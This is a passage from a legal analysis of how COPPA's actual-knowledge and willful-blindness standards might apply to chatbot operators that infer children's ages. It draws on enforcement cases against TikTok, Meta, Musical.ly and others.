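The FTC also said that it intended to begin a review of the COPPA Rule "in the coming months" to address age verification. The law firm Wiley's alert, *FTC Announces COPPA Policy Enforcement Statement, Forthcoming Rule Review* (2026), treats the planned review as one of the statement's two main announcements. The agency had proposed no amendments when the law firm Keller and Heckman published *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting Age Verification Technology*, and in early December 2026 there was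 no public sign that the review had begun.

### A sentence that only software reads

Suppose a user types "I'm 10" and no employee ever sees it. The best argument that the operator still has actual knowledge is that nobody at a large company reads the birth dates users enter on sign-up forms either. If knowledge required a human reader, an operator could ask every child's age and store the answers without legally knowing any of them, and COPPA would hardly ever apply to a large general-audience service. The FTC's examples of the advertising flag and the 11-year-old both avoid that result.

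The Supreme Court's decision in *Sulyma* supports the opposite view, because under it a person who receives information does not necessarily know it. The FTC's view also does not bind a court, and since 2024 federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. An operator that asks for a user's age on a form has chosen to find out, and its software handles the answer as an age. In a chat, however, "I'm 10" may be a joke or a line from a story, and the model may reply without any other system registering an age.

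The FTC has the better argument about forms. *Sulyma* concerned what one man was aware of, while a company has to learn most things about its users through systems it builds to collect that information. The same reasoning applies to a chat if the operator has built something to pick out ages, such as a classifier or a memory feature that saves "is in fifth grade" to the user's account. The argument is weaker if only the model that wrote the reply has processed the sentence. A reply such as "you're only 10" would still help the FTC, because it shows that the product processed the sentence as a statement about the user's age.

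### A probability

Some of an age classifier's estimates will be wrong. The FTC evidently does not think this prevents actual knowledge, since its definition includes tools that infer a "likely" age and it says the mechanisms it defines can give an operator actual knowledge. The FTC also accepts birth dates entered on forms, though these are unreliable too. It would also be odd for a method to be accurate enough to qualify for the FTC's promise if its results were always too doubtful to count as actual knowledge.

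But the FTC's example is a mechanism that has *identified* a user as 11. It does not address a 60% chance that the user is under 13, or an estimated age between 10 and 14. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Signals Relaxed COPPA Enforcement for Age Verification Technologies* reports that panelists at an FTC workshop in January 2026 asked what accuracy thresholds operators would have to meet. The policy statement, issued the next month, requires only that a method be likely to give "reasonably accurate" results. That is a condition for using the tool, and a tool that is accurate overall can still give an uncertain result for a particular 12-year-old.

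The usual standard of proof in civil cases, more likely than not, sets how convinced a court must be that the operator knew, but not how sure the operator must have been about the user's age. A court could be certain that an operator was aware of a 55% score and still have to decide whether being aware of that score counts as knowing that the user is a child.

If every flag at the loose threshold in the earlier example counted as actual knowledge, the operator would "know" something false about most of the people it flagged, and it would have to seek parental consent for tens of thousands of teenagers and adults. A flag at the strict threshold is much easier to describe as identifying a child.

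How the operator's own system classified the user is a better test than a fixed percentage. If the system places a user in an under-13 category and the operator treats the user accordingly, the operator will struggle to deny that it has identified a child. If the operator applies a content filter to everyone with a modest chance of being a child, it has only taken a precaution. A weakness of this test is that the operator chooses the categories and the threshold. It could set the threshold so high that the system almost never identifies anyone as a child, or omit an under-13 category altogether. A flag that means only "probably under 18" does not establish that COPPA covers the user, even if the same signals could have shown that the user was 11. Whether avoiding a more precise age estimate amounts to willful blindness depends on what people at the company believed and why they designed the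 system that way.

### An inference that leaves no record

A model may detect signs that a user is a child and answer in simpler words without ever stating an age. The operator arguably knows the user is a child, because its product treats the user as one. The operator also seems able to get the information easily, by having the model estimate each user's age. Under Perrier's proposed account of corporate knowledge, that might be enough to count as knowledge if the estimates were reliable.

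Under current law, a model's ability to infer that a user is a child almost certainly does not give the company actual knowledge of the user's age. No one at the company has a finding to be aware of, and nothing shows when the duty to contact a parent began. Querying the model about every user would also amount to investigating users' ages, which the FTC says general-audience operators need not do. If the model uses simpler language with a user, that is poor evidence that it has inferred the user is a child, because it may only be matching the way the user writes.

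The legal position changes once the operator saves the inference. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. If the operator stores reasoning that includes a line such as "the user is probably about nine," it has a record linked to an account, and the arguments about unread text and probabilities apply to that record.

The saved line may itself be personal information. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission said it could not treat an inference as a child's personal information if the underlying data came from someone other than the child, because COPPA regulates what operators collect from children. That exclusion does not cover an age inferred from the child's own messages. If the line is personal information, a parent who asked to see what the operator had collected could be entitled to see the inferred age too.

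## What counted as proof of knowledge in COPPA enforcement

An age that software infers from a conversation would be a fairly new kind of evidence in a COPPA case. In cases against social media, video and game companies, regulators have so far relied mostly on birth dates, parents' complaints, moderators' decisions and audience figures. Chatbot operators may hold equivalents of all of these, so it matters how close each comes to showing actual knowledge of a child's age.

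### Musical.ly, YouTube and Fortnite

Musical.ly was a video app that ByteDance bought in 2017 and merged into TikTok in 2018. It collected contact details from people who registered but did not ask for their age until July 2017, when it began blocking anyone who said they were under 13. The government sued in February 2019. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), the government alleged that a significant percentage of users were under 13, that the company was aware of this, and that thousands of parents had complained about accounts their children had opened without telling them.

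The government also alleged that the company had identified individual children. In a December 2016 interview, one of the founders was told that seven of the app's most popular users appeared to be under 13. The company then checked its other popular accounts and found 39 more. It sent all 46 users a message telling those under 13 to edit their profiles to say that a parent or talent manager ran the account, but did not check who replied. This evidence comes much closer than an audience percentage to showing that the company knew a particular user was a child, because someone had looked at the accounts and drawn a conclusion about their owners. A parent's complaint can be just as specific if it identifies the account.

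Musical.ly settled for $5.7 million, nearly twice the previous record for a COPPA penalty, without admitting the allegations. A March 2019 court order also required it to delete children's data and file sworn compliance reports for ten years. Because the case settled, no judge had to decide whether the complaints or the 46 accounts amounted to actual knowledge. The government had also alleged that the app was directed to children, a theory that would not have required proof of knowledge.

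Google and its subsidiary YouTube settled with the FTC and New York's attorney general in September 2019 for $170 million, also without admitting the allegations. The legal theory concerned channels, although Figueira and colleagues describe the case as one about child users whom the company failed to remove. Under the COPPA Rule, a company that collects data through someone else's service is covered if it actually knows that the service is directed to children. The regulators treated YouTube channels as such services, so they had to show that YouTube knew certain channels were for children, but not that it knew any viewer's age.

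Much of the evidence against YouTube came from its own marketing. For example, YouTube had told the toy company Mattel that it led the top television channels in reaching children aged 6 to 11. If a chatbot operator told advertisers that its chatbot was popular with sixth-graders, that would similarly help to show that the chatbot was directed to children, but it would not identify any particular child.

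Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, agreed in December 2022 to pay $275 million over COPPA claims, again without an admission. The FTC relied on surveys of players, the sale of Fortnite toys, and the company's dealings with players through its support service. Support messages resemble chatbot conversations because a child may mention their age while asking for help with something else. But Epic had employees to deal with support requests, while a chatbot's operator may have no one who reads the chats.

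### TikTok

The U.S. Department of Justice sued TikTok and ByteDance in August 2024. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) contains far more detail about knowledge than the public accounts of the earlier cases, but these are allegations that were never tested at trial because the case settled.

TikTok offered a restricted version, Kids Mode, to users who gave a birth date under 13. The government alleged that until at least late 2020, a child who had done so could start again with an earlier birth date and get a regular account. TikTok would then have received two contradictory birth dates from the same person and acted on the one that let it collect more data.

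Many parents later found their children's regular accounts and asked TikTok to delete them. Employees then checked the profile for an explicit admission of age, such as "I am in first grade." If they found none, TikTok asked the parent to fill in a second form and certify their relationship to the child under penalty of perjury. If the parent did not return the form, the account stayed active. The government examined a sample of about 1,700 accounts that had drawn complaints and deletion requests between March 2019 and December 2020. About 500 of them were still active in November 2021.

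TikTok's executive responsible for child safety in the United States had objected to the second form in 2018. He pointed out to the then chief executive that the company already had the username, the name of the person reporting and the child's age. If the parent did not reply, he wrote, "then we have actual knowledge of underage user and took no action!"

This is unusually direct evidence because it shows what a responsible person at the company believed about a specific kind of report. It would not have settled the case, since an executive can misuse a legal term and a report can be false, for instance when a classmate poses as a parent. But if TikTok doubted a report, it could have suspended the account while it checked. Instead, it allegedly left such accounts running.

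TikTok also searched profiles for phrases such as "4th grade" and "9 years old" and sent the matching accounts to moderators. According to the FTC, the moderators spent an average of five to seven seconds on each account. They could delete an account only if it met strict criteria. In January 2020 one moderator noted that TikTok kept accounts despite the "fact that we know the user is U13" (under 13), as long as the profile did not say so.

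Other moderators, who reviewed reported videos, could attach the label "Suspected Underaged User" but could not remove an account. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that until at least October 2022 their labels never reached the team that could remove accounts, and that this failure involved millions of accounts. Some accounts that moderators had marked for deletion also stayed active, and in a 2021 chat an employee said she usually came across three or four of them a day.

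If these allegations are true, TikTok's moderators had often concluded that a particular user was a child. TikTok could have argued that the label "suspected" shows only suspicion, or that a video reviewer's opinion was not the company's knowledge if it never reached anyone with authority to act. The second argument seems weak because it would protect a company that had built a broken reporting channel.

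In 2020, TikTok classified millions more Americans as aged 14 or younger than there were 13- and 14-year-olds in the country. Unless the classification was badly wrong, many of those users must have been under 13, but this statistical evidence does not show which ones.

TikTok's "grade level" algorithm is the closest parallel to a chatbot operator's age inference. It estimated users' ages from their behavior for purposes such as advertising. In November 2019 an employee described it as more accurate than the birth dates users entered, and said that a search using it would show "many users under 13." The government alleged that TikTok never used the algorithm to find and remove children's accounts. It also alleged that TikTok appeared to have designed the algorithm to avoid learning who was under 13, citing its lowest age band, which was "under 15" in 2020 and later "under 16."

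These allegations are not fully consistent. If the lowest age band was "under 15", the employee could not have used the bands to pick out users under 13. The bands may have changed between 2019 and 2020, or the employee may have been speaking loosely. A trial might have settled which. If the algorithm had once identified users under 13, that would be strong evidence that the company could do so and chose to stop.

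### The TikTok settlement and the private suits

TikTok settled in August 2026 for $400 million. *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with Justice Department over children's privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company agreed to pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million once a court vacated (cancelled) the 2019 order against Musical.ly. The legal-technology publication ComplexDiscovery notes that the public documents do not divide the sum between penalties and other purposes, so it is unclear how much of it is a penalty for the alleged violations.

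On the day it announced the settlement, the government asked the court to vacate the order. It argued that TikTok's US business was now majority American-owned and would have to obey COPPA anyway. A TikTok employee supported the request with a sworn declaration. According to PPC Land, she stated that the company currently uses AI to scan users' profiles, captions and direct messages for signs that they are underage, and that flagged accounts then go through two levels of human review. She gave no error rates. The declaration shows that a large platform already treats what people write in private messages as evidence of age.

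On September 21, 2026, the judge refused to approve the part of the deal that would have ended the order, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026). Law360's *'So What?'* reports that he said the Justice Department had given him no information about why he should end it. While the order stands, the condition for the last $100 million is unmet, and a COPPA violation by TikTok could also be contempt of court.

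Families cannot sue under COPPA, so they have brought claims against TikTok under state law. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that COPPA does not block state-law claims over conduct that COPPA forbids. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Consumers Win Final Order Advancing Kids' Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that on November 6, 2025, Judge George Wu refused to dismiss most claims in a proposed class action against TikTok over children's data. The surviving claims include negligence, invasion of privacy and unfair competition under the laws of seven states. The ruling did not establish that TikTok knew any user's age.

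### Sendit

Iconic Hearts makes Sendit, an app for exchanging anonymous messages. In September 2025 the government sued the company and its chief executive, alleging among other things that the app had collected children's phone numbers, birth dates and photos without their parents' consent. The evidence of knowledge was much simpler than in the TikTok case. In 2022 alone, more than 116,000 users had reported that they were under 13. These reports match the FTC's 1999 example of a user giving their age at registration. The possibility that users enter false birth dates became a serious issue in the case against Meta.

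### The states' case against Meta

Thirty-three states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in October 2023. They accused it of designing features that harmed young users, misleading the public about the harm, and collecting data from children under 13 in violation of COPPA. The states alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of under-13 users on Instagram since early 2019 and had disabled only a fraction of the accounts. In October 2024, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed much of the case to continue. By June 2026, 29 states remained in the case.

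The states obtained internal Meta documents in discovery. In one, Meta estimated that Facebook had about five million monthly U.S. web visitors under 13, and the writer noted that Google's rival network was "way behind in this segment." In another, an employee wrote that 11- and 12-year-olds were not very different from 13- and 14-year-olds. Meta also tracked users aged 12 to 15 as a single group. These records are embarrassing for a company whose services exclude children under 13, but like the TikTok statistics, they describe the audience as a whole.

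In February 2026 Meta asked for summary judgment. It argued that its platforms were for a general audience and that the states could not show it knew that particular users were under 13. The states asked the judge to rule in their favor on several points, including actual knowledge. She decided both motions on June 29.

Accounts of the ruling differ. The Daily Journal's *Judge finds Meta violated child privacy law* (2026) opens by reporting that Meta violated COPPA, but then explains that the judge did not decide whether Meta had to follow COPPA. The California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026) mentions the finding on parental consent but not the undecided question.

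The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) granted the states summary judgment on one element of their COPPA claim, that Meta had not sent notices to parents or asked for their consent. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found no genuine dispute about this, since Meta's position was that it did not have to do either. To prove a violation, the states still had to show at trial either that the platforms were at least partly directed to children or that Meta had actual knowledge. She treated the estimate of five million visitors as evidence on whether the platforms were directed to children.

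### Four kinds of evidence in the Meta order

Gonzalez Rogers applied the Supreme Court's decisions in *Sulyma* and *Global-Tech* to COPPA and treated willful blindness as a form of actual knowledge. The states argued that Meta had actual knowledge about four groups of accounts. Meta answered that it had only "suspicions" about each group.

When a user changes their birth date to one that makes them under 13, Meta suspends the account, then schedules it for deletion if the user does not prove within 30 days that they are at least 13. Meta had told the FTC that it presumes these users are too young, and an employee had described such a change as "explicit knowledge of U13." But another employee had reported that 70% of the accounts with such a change seemed to be involved in fraud. Their owners apparently wanted Meta to delete the accounts and the record of what they had done. The judge observed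 that Meta did not claim all of the accounts were fraudulent, but she left the question for trial.

If the 70% figure is right, any one of these accounts probably did not belong to a child, yet Meta could be almost certain that the group included many children. The order does not resolve whether that is enough to prove knowledge, but it shows that even a stated age, the simplest evidence available, may not be enough to win a case without a trial if the company has data showing that users often lie about their age.

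**Human review.** Meta's reviewers suspended accounts whose owners listed an age under 13 or posted photos suggesting it. Under one version of the instructions, reviewers had to suspend an account if the same child appeared in a quarter to a half of the photos and no single teenager or adult appeared in more than two. The states argued that a reviewer who suspends an account under such a rule knows that the user is a child. Meta produced evidence that it told reviewers to suspend accounts when they were unsure, so a suspension might mean only that the user could be under 13.

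Meta's reviewers applied a loose standard, similar to a loose threshold in a classifier, and Meta could cite their mistakes to deny knowing that a user was under 13. That argument weakens as reviewers decide more carefully.

Users can connect their Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta's software can also predict that two accounts belong to the same person, which the company calls soft-matching. The states argued that Meta was willfully blind because it had suspended accounts as underage but deliberately left the matching accounts alone. In a 2020 memo, an employee wrote that Meta had "deprioritized u13 enforcement" because knowing about under-13 users put COPPA compliance at risk, which "incentivizes not knowing." The states also cited a remark that it was hard to defend using soft-matching for advertising but not for managing users' ages.

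Meta replied that a parent might link an account to a teenager's for supervision, and that a soft match is only a probability. The states had a document describing matches with more than 99% confidence, but Meta said it reached that accuracy only in limited situations. Soft-matching predicts who owns an account, not how old they are, so this dispute did not test age inference. Of the disputes in the case, it still comes closest to the question of whether a company knows what its software predicts, and the judge left it for trial.

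**Deleted accounts.** The states argued that Meta knows a user is a child by the time it deletes the account. Meta answered that a deletion shows only that the user did not appeal successfully. It also produced evidence that attackers had triggered suspensions to get other people's accounts disabled. Gonzalez Rogers again found the facts in dispute.

### Knowledge that arrives after the data

Meta also argued that COPPA applies only to data an operator collects when it already knows that the user is a child, so learning a user's age later would not make the company liable for using data it already had. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument as a matter of law. She reasoned that an operator must collect some data to determine whether a user is under 13, so Meta's reading would make the provision meaningless. She also cited the COPPA Rule, which covers "collecting or maintaining" a child's information,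 and concluded that it barred Meta from keeping or using a user's personal information after discovering that the user was a child.

For chatbots, this ruling may matter more than the disputes over evidence. An operator that infers a user's age from a conversation has already collected that conversation. If other courts agree with Gonzalez Rogers, the operator could not defend itself by saying it learned the user was nine only after storing three weeks of chats. It would need a parent's consent to keep or use those chats.

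The states claimed that Meta had used data from suspended accounts to train AI models. A company witness suggested that Meta was likely to use data during the period before deletion, which sometimes lasted six months or a year. Meta said it marked such data as off-limits for business purposes and did not train models on it. The judge found enough evidence for a trial but not enough to rule for the states. She also declined to apply a four-year time limit to the states' COPPA claims, so internal records could remain relevant for a long time.

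### The consent judgment

The trial began on August 18, 2026. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) describes it as a bellwether (test) trial involving California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. On August 26, the parties filed a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order, and Gonzalez Rogers signed it the same day. The trial therefore ended without a finding on whether Meta had actual knowledge of any child's age.

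The Alabama Attorney General values the settlement at $17.1 billion nationwide, while PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) puts the maximum at $17.2 billion over ten years. Neither figure is comparable to the earlier COPPA penalties, because the settlement also covers the claims about harmful design and deception. Among other changes, Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default and cut off their access after two hours a day and overnight. It has six months to make the product changes.

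Under the judgment, Meta also committed to building a model that detects users under 13, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture*. Meta may keep the data it uses for age assurance only long enough to determine a user's age status, with exceptions for certain data, including some about children under 13. The attorneys general released specified claims under COPPA and similar state laws over the data Meta needs for detection, and Meta's commitment to build the model depends on that release.

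To train a model to recognize children, a company needs examples of what children do on its service, but the states had accused Meta of, among other things, keeping children's data without parental consent. The states' release addresses this difficulty, and unlike the FTC's February 2026 policy statement, it is part of a binding settlement. But it protects only Meta, not a chatbot operator that builds a similar model.

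### Settlements and precedent

Musical.ly, Google, Epic, TikTok and Meta all settled, and none of their cases produced an appellate ruling on what proves actual knowledge of a child's age. The June 2026 order contains the most detailed judicial examination of the evidence in these cases, but it came from one trial judge, and other courts need not follow it. On knowledge, she decided mainly that the facts needed a trial.

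A settlement shows what evidence a regulator considered strong enough to bring a case. It is weaker evidence of what a court would have decided, because a company may settle for reasons other than the strength of the evidence. When the government sued TikTok, the maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation, so 10,000 violations could have cost more than $517 million. With millions of accounts at issue, even a company with a good defense on knowledge might have preferred to settle.

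| Evidence | Examples | How far courts tested it in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Declared age | Sendit users who reported being under 13; Meta users who changed their birth dates | The judge in the Meta case left it for trial because of evidence that many of the changes were false |
| Complaints | Parents' reports to Musical.ly and TikTok | Both cases settled without a ruling on whether a report gives actual knowledge |
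| Moderator review | TikTok's labels for suspected children; Meta's suspensions | The judge left Meta's suspensions for trial; the TikTok case settled |
| Company statistics | Meta's estimate of five million visitors under 13; TikTok's age classifications | The judge accepted Meta's estimate as evidence that Facebook might be partly directed to children, not as proof of knowledge about particular users |
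| Model predictions | TikTok's "grade level"; Meta's soft-matching of accounts | The judge left soft-matching for trial, including the claim of willful blindness; no court ruled on "grade level" |

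## Willful blindness: when choosing not to find out counts as knowing

A Meta employee wrote in a memo that the risk of violating COPPA "incentivizes not knowing" about children. Courts have dealt with this temptation since about 1860 through willful blindness, a doctrine that treats some people who avoided learning a fact as if they had known it. Under the leading definition, from the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech*, a person must both believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

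Suppose a moderator at a chatbot company tells her manager that one account's messages look like a nine-year-old's. The manager agrees that the user is almost certainly a child but tells her not to open the profile, which shows a birth date, because the company would then have to contact a parent. He is willfully blind. If he had recognized only a substantial risk that the user was a child and left the account active, he would have been reckless. If the possibility had never occurred to him, though it should have, he would have been negligent. Under *Global-Tech*, neither recklessness nor negligence counts as knowledge.

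In footnotes to its opinion (as reproduced on FindLaw), the Court traces the doctrine to English law. It had reached American courts by 1882, when a federal judge told a jury that a person may not "close his eyes, when he pleases, upon all sources of information" and then plead ignorance. Courts used it mainly in criminal cases, where many statutes require proof that the defendant acted knowingly. They reasoned that people who shield themselves from clear evidence are as blameworthy as people who know, and that anyone who knows enough to avoid the proof in effect knows the fact. In *Global-Tech*, the Court applied the doctrine to a civil patent dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), this was the first time the Supreme Court let willful blindness substitute for actual knowledge.

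To use willful blindness against a chatbot operator under COPPA, the government would have to show that someone at the company believed a user was very probably a child and that the company deliberately avoided confirming it. It would also have to persuade the court that willful blindness counts as knowledge under the statute.

### Belief about which user?

An operator that knows only that 20,000 of its million users are under 13 is certain that it has child users, but any one account has just a 2% chance of belonging to a child. In *Global-Tech*, the only fact to avoid learning was whether a patent covered SEB's fryer. COPPA's duties concern individual children, and the Federal Trade Commission wrote in its 2024 notice that the rule already covers an operator that willfully disregards "the fact that a particular user is a child." Meta relied on a similar distinction in February 2026. According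 to MLex's *Meta says US states can't show COPPA violations in product liability case* (2026), it argued that the states could not establish that it had actual knowledge that certain users whose data had trained AI models were under 13.

A belief about a group can still become a belief about its members if the group is narrow enough. Suppose an operator's audit finds that nine in ten accounts that mention "my fourth-grade teacher" belong to children. A manager who reads the audit has good reason to think that any such account is very probably a child's, even if she has never seen a username. *Global-Tech* does not address this kind of case, but its test seems to fit.

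The Court gave no figure for "high probability." In the earlier example of a classifier on a service with few children, a flag at the loose threshold was right about 25% of the time, which is clearly too low. A flag that is right 89% of the time might be enough, provided someone at the company knew how reliable it was.

That proviso matters because the test is subjective, and a score in a database is not a belief. It also matters who held the belief, an issue that arose in the states' case against Meta in a dispute about public statements. Meta argued that what some employees believed about the addictiveness of its products could not be imputed to the executives who made the statements. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the claims proceed because there was evidence, including emails sent to the executives, that they may have known themselves. A plaintiff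 alleging willful blindness would likewise want evidence that the people who decided not to look had already seen warning signs.

### What counts as avoiding the fact

In the deep fryer case, the appeals court upheld the verdict against Pentalpha, the company that copied the fryer, finding that it had deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected this "deliberate indifference" test, partly because it did not require active efforts to avoid knowing. By that reasoning, a company that never builds an age detector seems to be indifferent at most.

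Pentalpha had chosen to copy an unmarked fryer, but the Court found it "even more telling" that the company's chief executive, John Sham, did not tell its patent lawyer that the design was a copy. Sham was a named inventor on numerous US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings. The Court could not think of any motive for withholding the information except to create "plausible deniability." When asked whether the lawyer would have done better with the information, Sham answered only that a patent search is not an "easy job."

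Failing to act can therefore be a deliberate step if the only believable reason for it is to avoid learning the fact. The Court also listed decisions from other appeals courts that it considered consistent with its test. Under one of them, ignorance is deliberate when a person has facts that make a crime particularly likely and intentionally fails to investigate them.

Much depends on why an operator has no detector. A small company may lack the money, or may have tried a detector and found that most of its flags were wrong. Another may object to profiling its users. Sham had no comparable explanation.

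### Does blindness satisfy "actual knowledge"?

COPPA requires "actual knowledge", while *Global-Tech* interpreted a patent provision that does not mention knowledge. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected to applying willful blindness even there. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and judges should not broaden a statute by analogy. He pointed out that a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is untrue.

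The history of COPPA partly supports his objection. According to the FTC's 2024 notice, Congress first drafted the law to cover operators that "knowingly" collect children's information, a term that can include constructive knowledge. It then changed the standard to "actual knowledge." An operator could argue that Congress meant to exclude willful blindness too. The better reading is probably that Congress excluded only constructive knowledge, which requires no belief, whereas a willfully blind operator already believes that the user is probably a child.

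Like NetChoice, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2024), a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 member companies, argued that Congress did not mean to include constructive knowledge. Its comments on the standard do not mention willful disregard.

In *Sulyma*, the pension case, the Supreme Court interpreted "actual knowledge" to exclude facts a person is unaware of, "however close at hand the fact might be," as quoted in Shearman's *US Supreme Court Holds Plaintiffs Need Actual Knowledge*. The Court left open whether willful blindness could count as actual knowledge. Shnitser points out in *Opinion analysis* that Intel had not argued that actual knowledge was established in the case.

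In a footnote to the 2024 proposal, the FTC said that actual knowledge includes willful disregard. It was responding to commenters who wanted the rule to cover operators that ignore their users' ages. The footnote cites *Global-Tech* but does not quote the Court's two requirements, so it is unclear whether the FTC uses "willful disregard" to mean exactly what the Court meant by "willful blindness." A footnote in a proposal does not bind courts, but in June 2026 the judge in the Meta case treated willful blindness as a form of actual knowledge under COPPA, and other courts will probably do the same.

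Even a court that agreed with Kennedy might not help the operator much. He thought the facts behind a claim of willful blindness are often good evidence of actual knowledge, because juries have to infer knowledge from a defendant's conduct. A memo explaining why a company should not check an account could persuade a jury that the memo's author already knew who was using the account.

### Six choices a developer might make

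Take a general-audience chatbot whose managers have seen a reliable estimate that 2% of its users are under 13.

A company that never builds a classifier meets neither requirement for willful blindness. Its managers have no belief about any particular account, and ordinary reasons such as cost can explain why they didn't build one. If an email showed that they dropped the project to avoid learning which users were children, a court could find deliberate avoidance, but the managers would still lack the required belief.

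Switching off a working classifier that flags children's accounts is an action, so whether it counts as avoidance depends on the reason. If three-quarters of the flags were wrong, the managers can say that they withdrew a bad tool. Their position is much worse if they withdrew an accurate one the week after a lawyer explained that each flag could require parental consent. Willful blindness also requires a belief, which depends on what the managers saw before the classifier was switched off. A manager who read a list of accounts that were each very probably a child's has the required belief about those accounts, and arguably has actual knowledge, but she has no belief about a child who signs up the following month.

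**Setting the threshold so high that the system rarely flags anyone** could meet both requirements. Suppose the system flags only accounts with at least a 99% chance of belonging to a child, and the team's checks with real users show that more than 90% of accounts just below that level also belong to children. An engineer who knows this believes that each of those unflagged accounts is very probably a child's. If the company chose 99% to avoid identifying these children, it also took a deliberate step. But a strict threshold also has a legitimate purpose, because it keeps adults from losing their accounts by mistake. The most useful evidence would be records of which thresholds the company tested and why it rejected the lower ones.

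Training a model not to comment on age changes what it writes, but the model may still adjust its answers to signs that the user is a child. Figueira and colleagues suspected that commercial chatbots were designed to be evasive about children, though their audit could not show why they were evasive. The training might count as deliberate avoidance if the developer expected remarks about age to end up in its logs and wanted to keep them out. It could equally be meant to avoid offending adults by telling them they sound like children. In either case, the training does not show that anyone believed anything about a particular user.

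Deleting a score after an employee has read it removes evidence of the employee's knowledge, but the employee still knew. Kennedy noted that a jury may be justified in inferring knowledge from attempts to eliminate evidence. If the system erases every score before anyone sees it, the deletion could count as a deliberate step to avoid knowing, but there may be nobody who held the belief that willful blindness also requires. The operator may also have a good reason to delete scores, since the FTC's February 2026 policy statement requires prompt deletion of information collected to determine age.

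**Limiting internal research.** A company that forbids surveys of 10-year-olds deliberately avoids learning how many children use its chatbot. But a survey would rarely reveal which accounts belong to children, so the ban does not meet either requirement of willful blindness for a particular user. It could still help a plaintiff prove the motive for another decision, such as the choice of threshold.

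### Willful disregard

Several of these choices are riskier under state laws that use the phrase "willful disregard." Florida's SB 262 and California's consumer privacy law treat a company that willfully disregards a user's age as having actual knowledge of it. Connecticut and Colorado list willful disregard as an alternative to actual knowledge. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, willful disregard usually means deciding not to ask about a user's age when the circumstances suggest the operator knew or should have known the user was a child.

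"Should have known" makes the test partly objective, so a plaintiff might not need to prove what any employee believed. Deciding not to ask can also be enough, even if the company does nothing else to avoid finding out. The draft rule from Florida's attorney general goes furthest, because ignoring readily available signs that a user is a child is enough if the company then "failed to perform reasonable age verification."

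Suppose a chatbot's memory feature has saved "is in fifth grade" to a user's account. Under *Global-Tech*, that line is enough to establish knowledge only if someone at the company believed the user was very probably a child and avoided checking. Under the Florida draft, it could be enough if the operator did nothing about it. Never building a classifier would be no defense when the operator's own records already contained a sign of the user's age.

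Colorado's provisions, which took effect on October 1, 2025, require consent before a company uses a minor's data for targeted advertising, for example, or uses design features that significantly extend a minor's use of a service. They do not require age verification, and a company that makes a commercially reasonable estimate of a user's age is not liable if the estimate is wrong. It is unclear how much Colorado's standard adds to actual knowledge. "Willfully" ordinarily suggests a choice, so a defendant could argue that willful disregard means no more than willful blindness. The FTC's footnote, which cites *Global-Tech* for willful disregard, would support that argument.

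A 2025 student report on the Colorado law examined what Roblox (an online game platform), TikTok and Character.AI, all open to minors, already hold about their users' ages. All three asked for a birth date at signup. The students modified iPhones to read the data passing between each app and its servers. They found no sign of age data before the user entered a birth date. Afterward, fields such as "userAge" and "birthdate" appeared repeatedly across several sessions, which suggests that the companies had stored the answer.

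The platforms also used age in their products. Roblox let advertisers target players by age range, and Character.AI had a separate model for teenagers. TikTok said in its privacy policy that it inferred users' ages from the information it collected.

The students then built a mock-up tool to test whether a platform could infer age from language alone. They had ChatGPT write between 673 and 1,781 messages for each platform in the style of minors and adults, and trained a separate classifier on each set. The classifiers relied on up to 1,000 words and two-word phrases. On messages held back from training, they told teenagers from adults with 73% accuracy for TikTok and 76% for Character.AI. Accuracy was 80% for Roblox, where the classifier also had to identify children under 13.

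These figures may not be good enough to support a finding of willful disregard, as the students acknowledged. Of their five indicators of what a platform knows, they rated inference from behavior as the least certain and rated declared birth dates and age fields in network traffic as the most certain. They examined only three apps through a small number of interactions and did not determine whether any company had broken the law. Because ChatGPT also wrote the test messages, the accuracy figures are weak evidence about real children. The findings on declared ages are more useful, since an operator that stores a birth date and uses it to sell advertising can hardly claim it had no reason to think the user was a minor.

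### Reasons for not looking

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has maintained since 1999 that operators of general-audience services need not find out how old their users are. In 2025 it also declined to require further verification by mixed-audience services that rely on users to state their ages, saying it lacked adequate evidence of the benefits and burdens. An operator can therefore answer many accusations of willful blindness by saying that it had no duty to investigate.

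That answer works against a claim that the operator should have searched a million accounts for children, but it does not help the manager who already believed that the user was a child and told the moderator not to open the profile. Willful blindness does not create a general duty to investigate, but it prevents people who stopped just short of confirming what they believed from using ignorance as an excuse.

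A service that looks for children among its users also has to examine everyone else. In comments summarized in the FTC's 2024 notice, the Family Online Safety Institute warned that a constructive knowledge standard could lead services to treat all users as children or to collect more data from all of them. Digital Content Next feared that some companies would withdraw material meant for teenagers and young adults. A chatbot operator already has its users' conversations, so it may need no new data to run a classifier that estimates age. But the classifier adds a new and possibly sensitive label to every account, and an adult mistakenly labeled a child may have to submit a selfie or an ID to remove the label.

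The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation acknowledged that operators have a "perverse incentive" to avoid gaining actual knowledge that a user is a child. It preferred to make that knowledge harder to avoid. Willful blindness does this only when someone already believes that a particular user is very probably a child.

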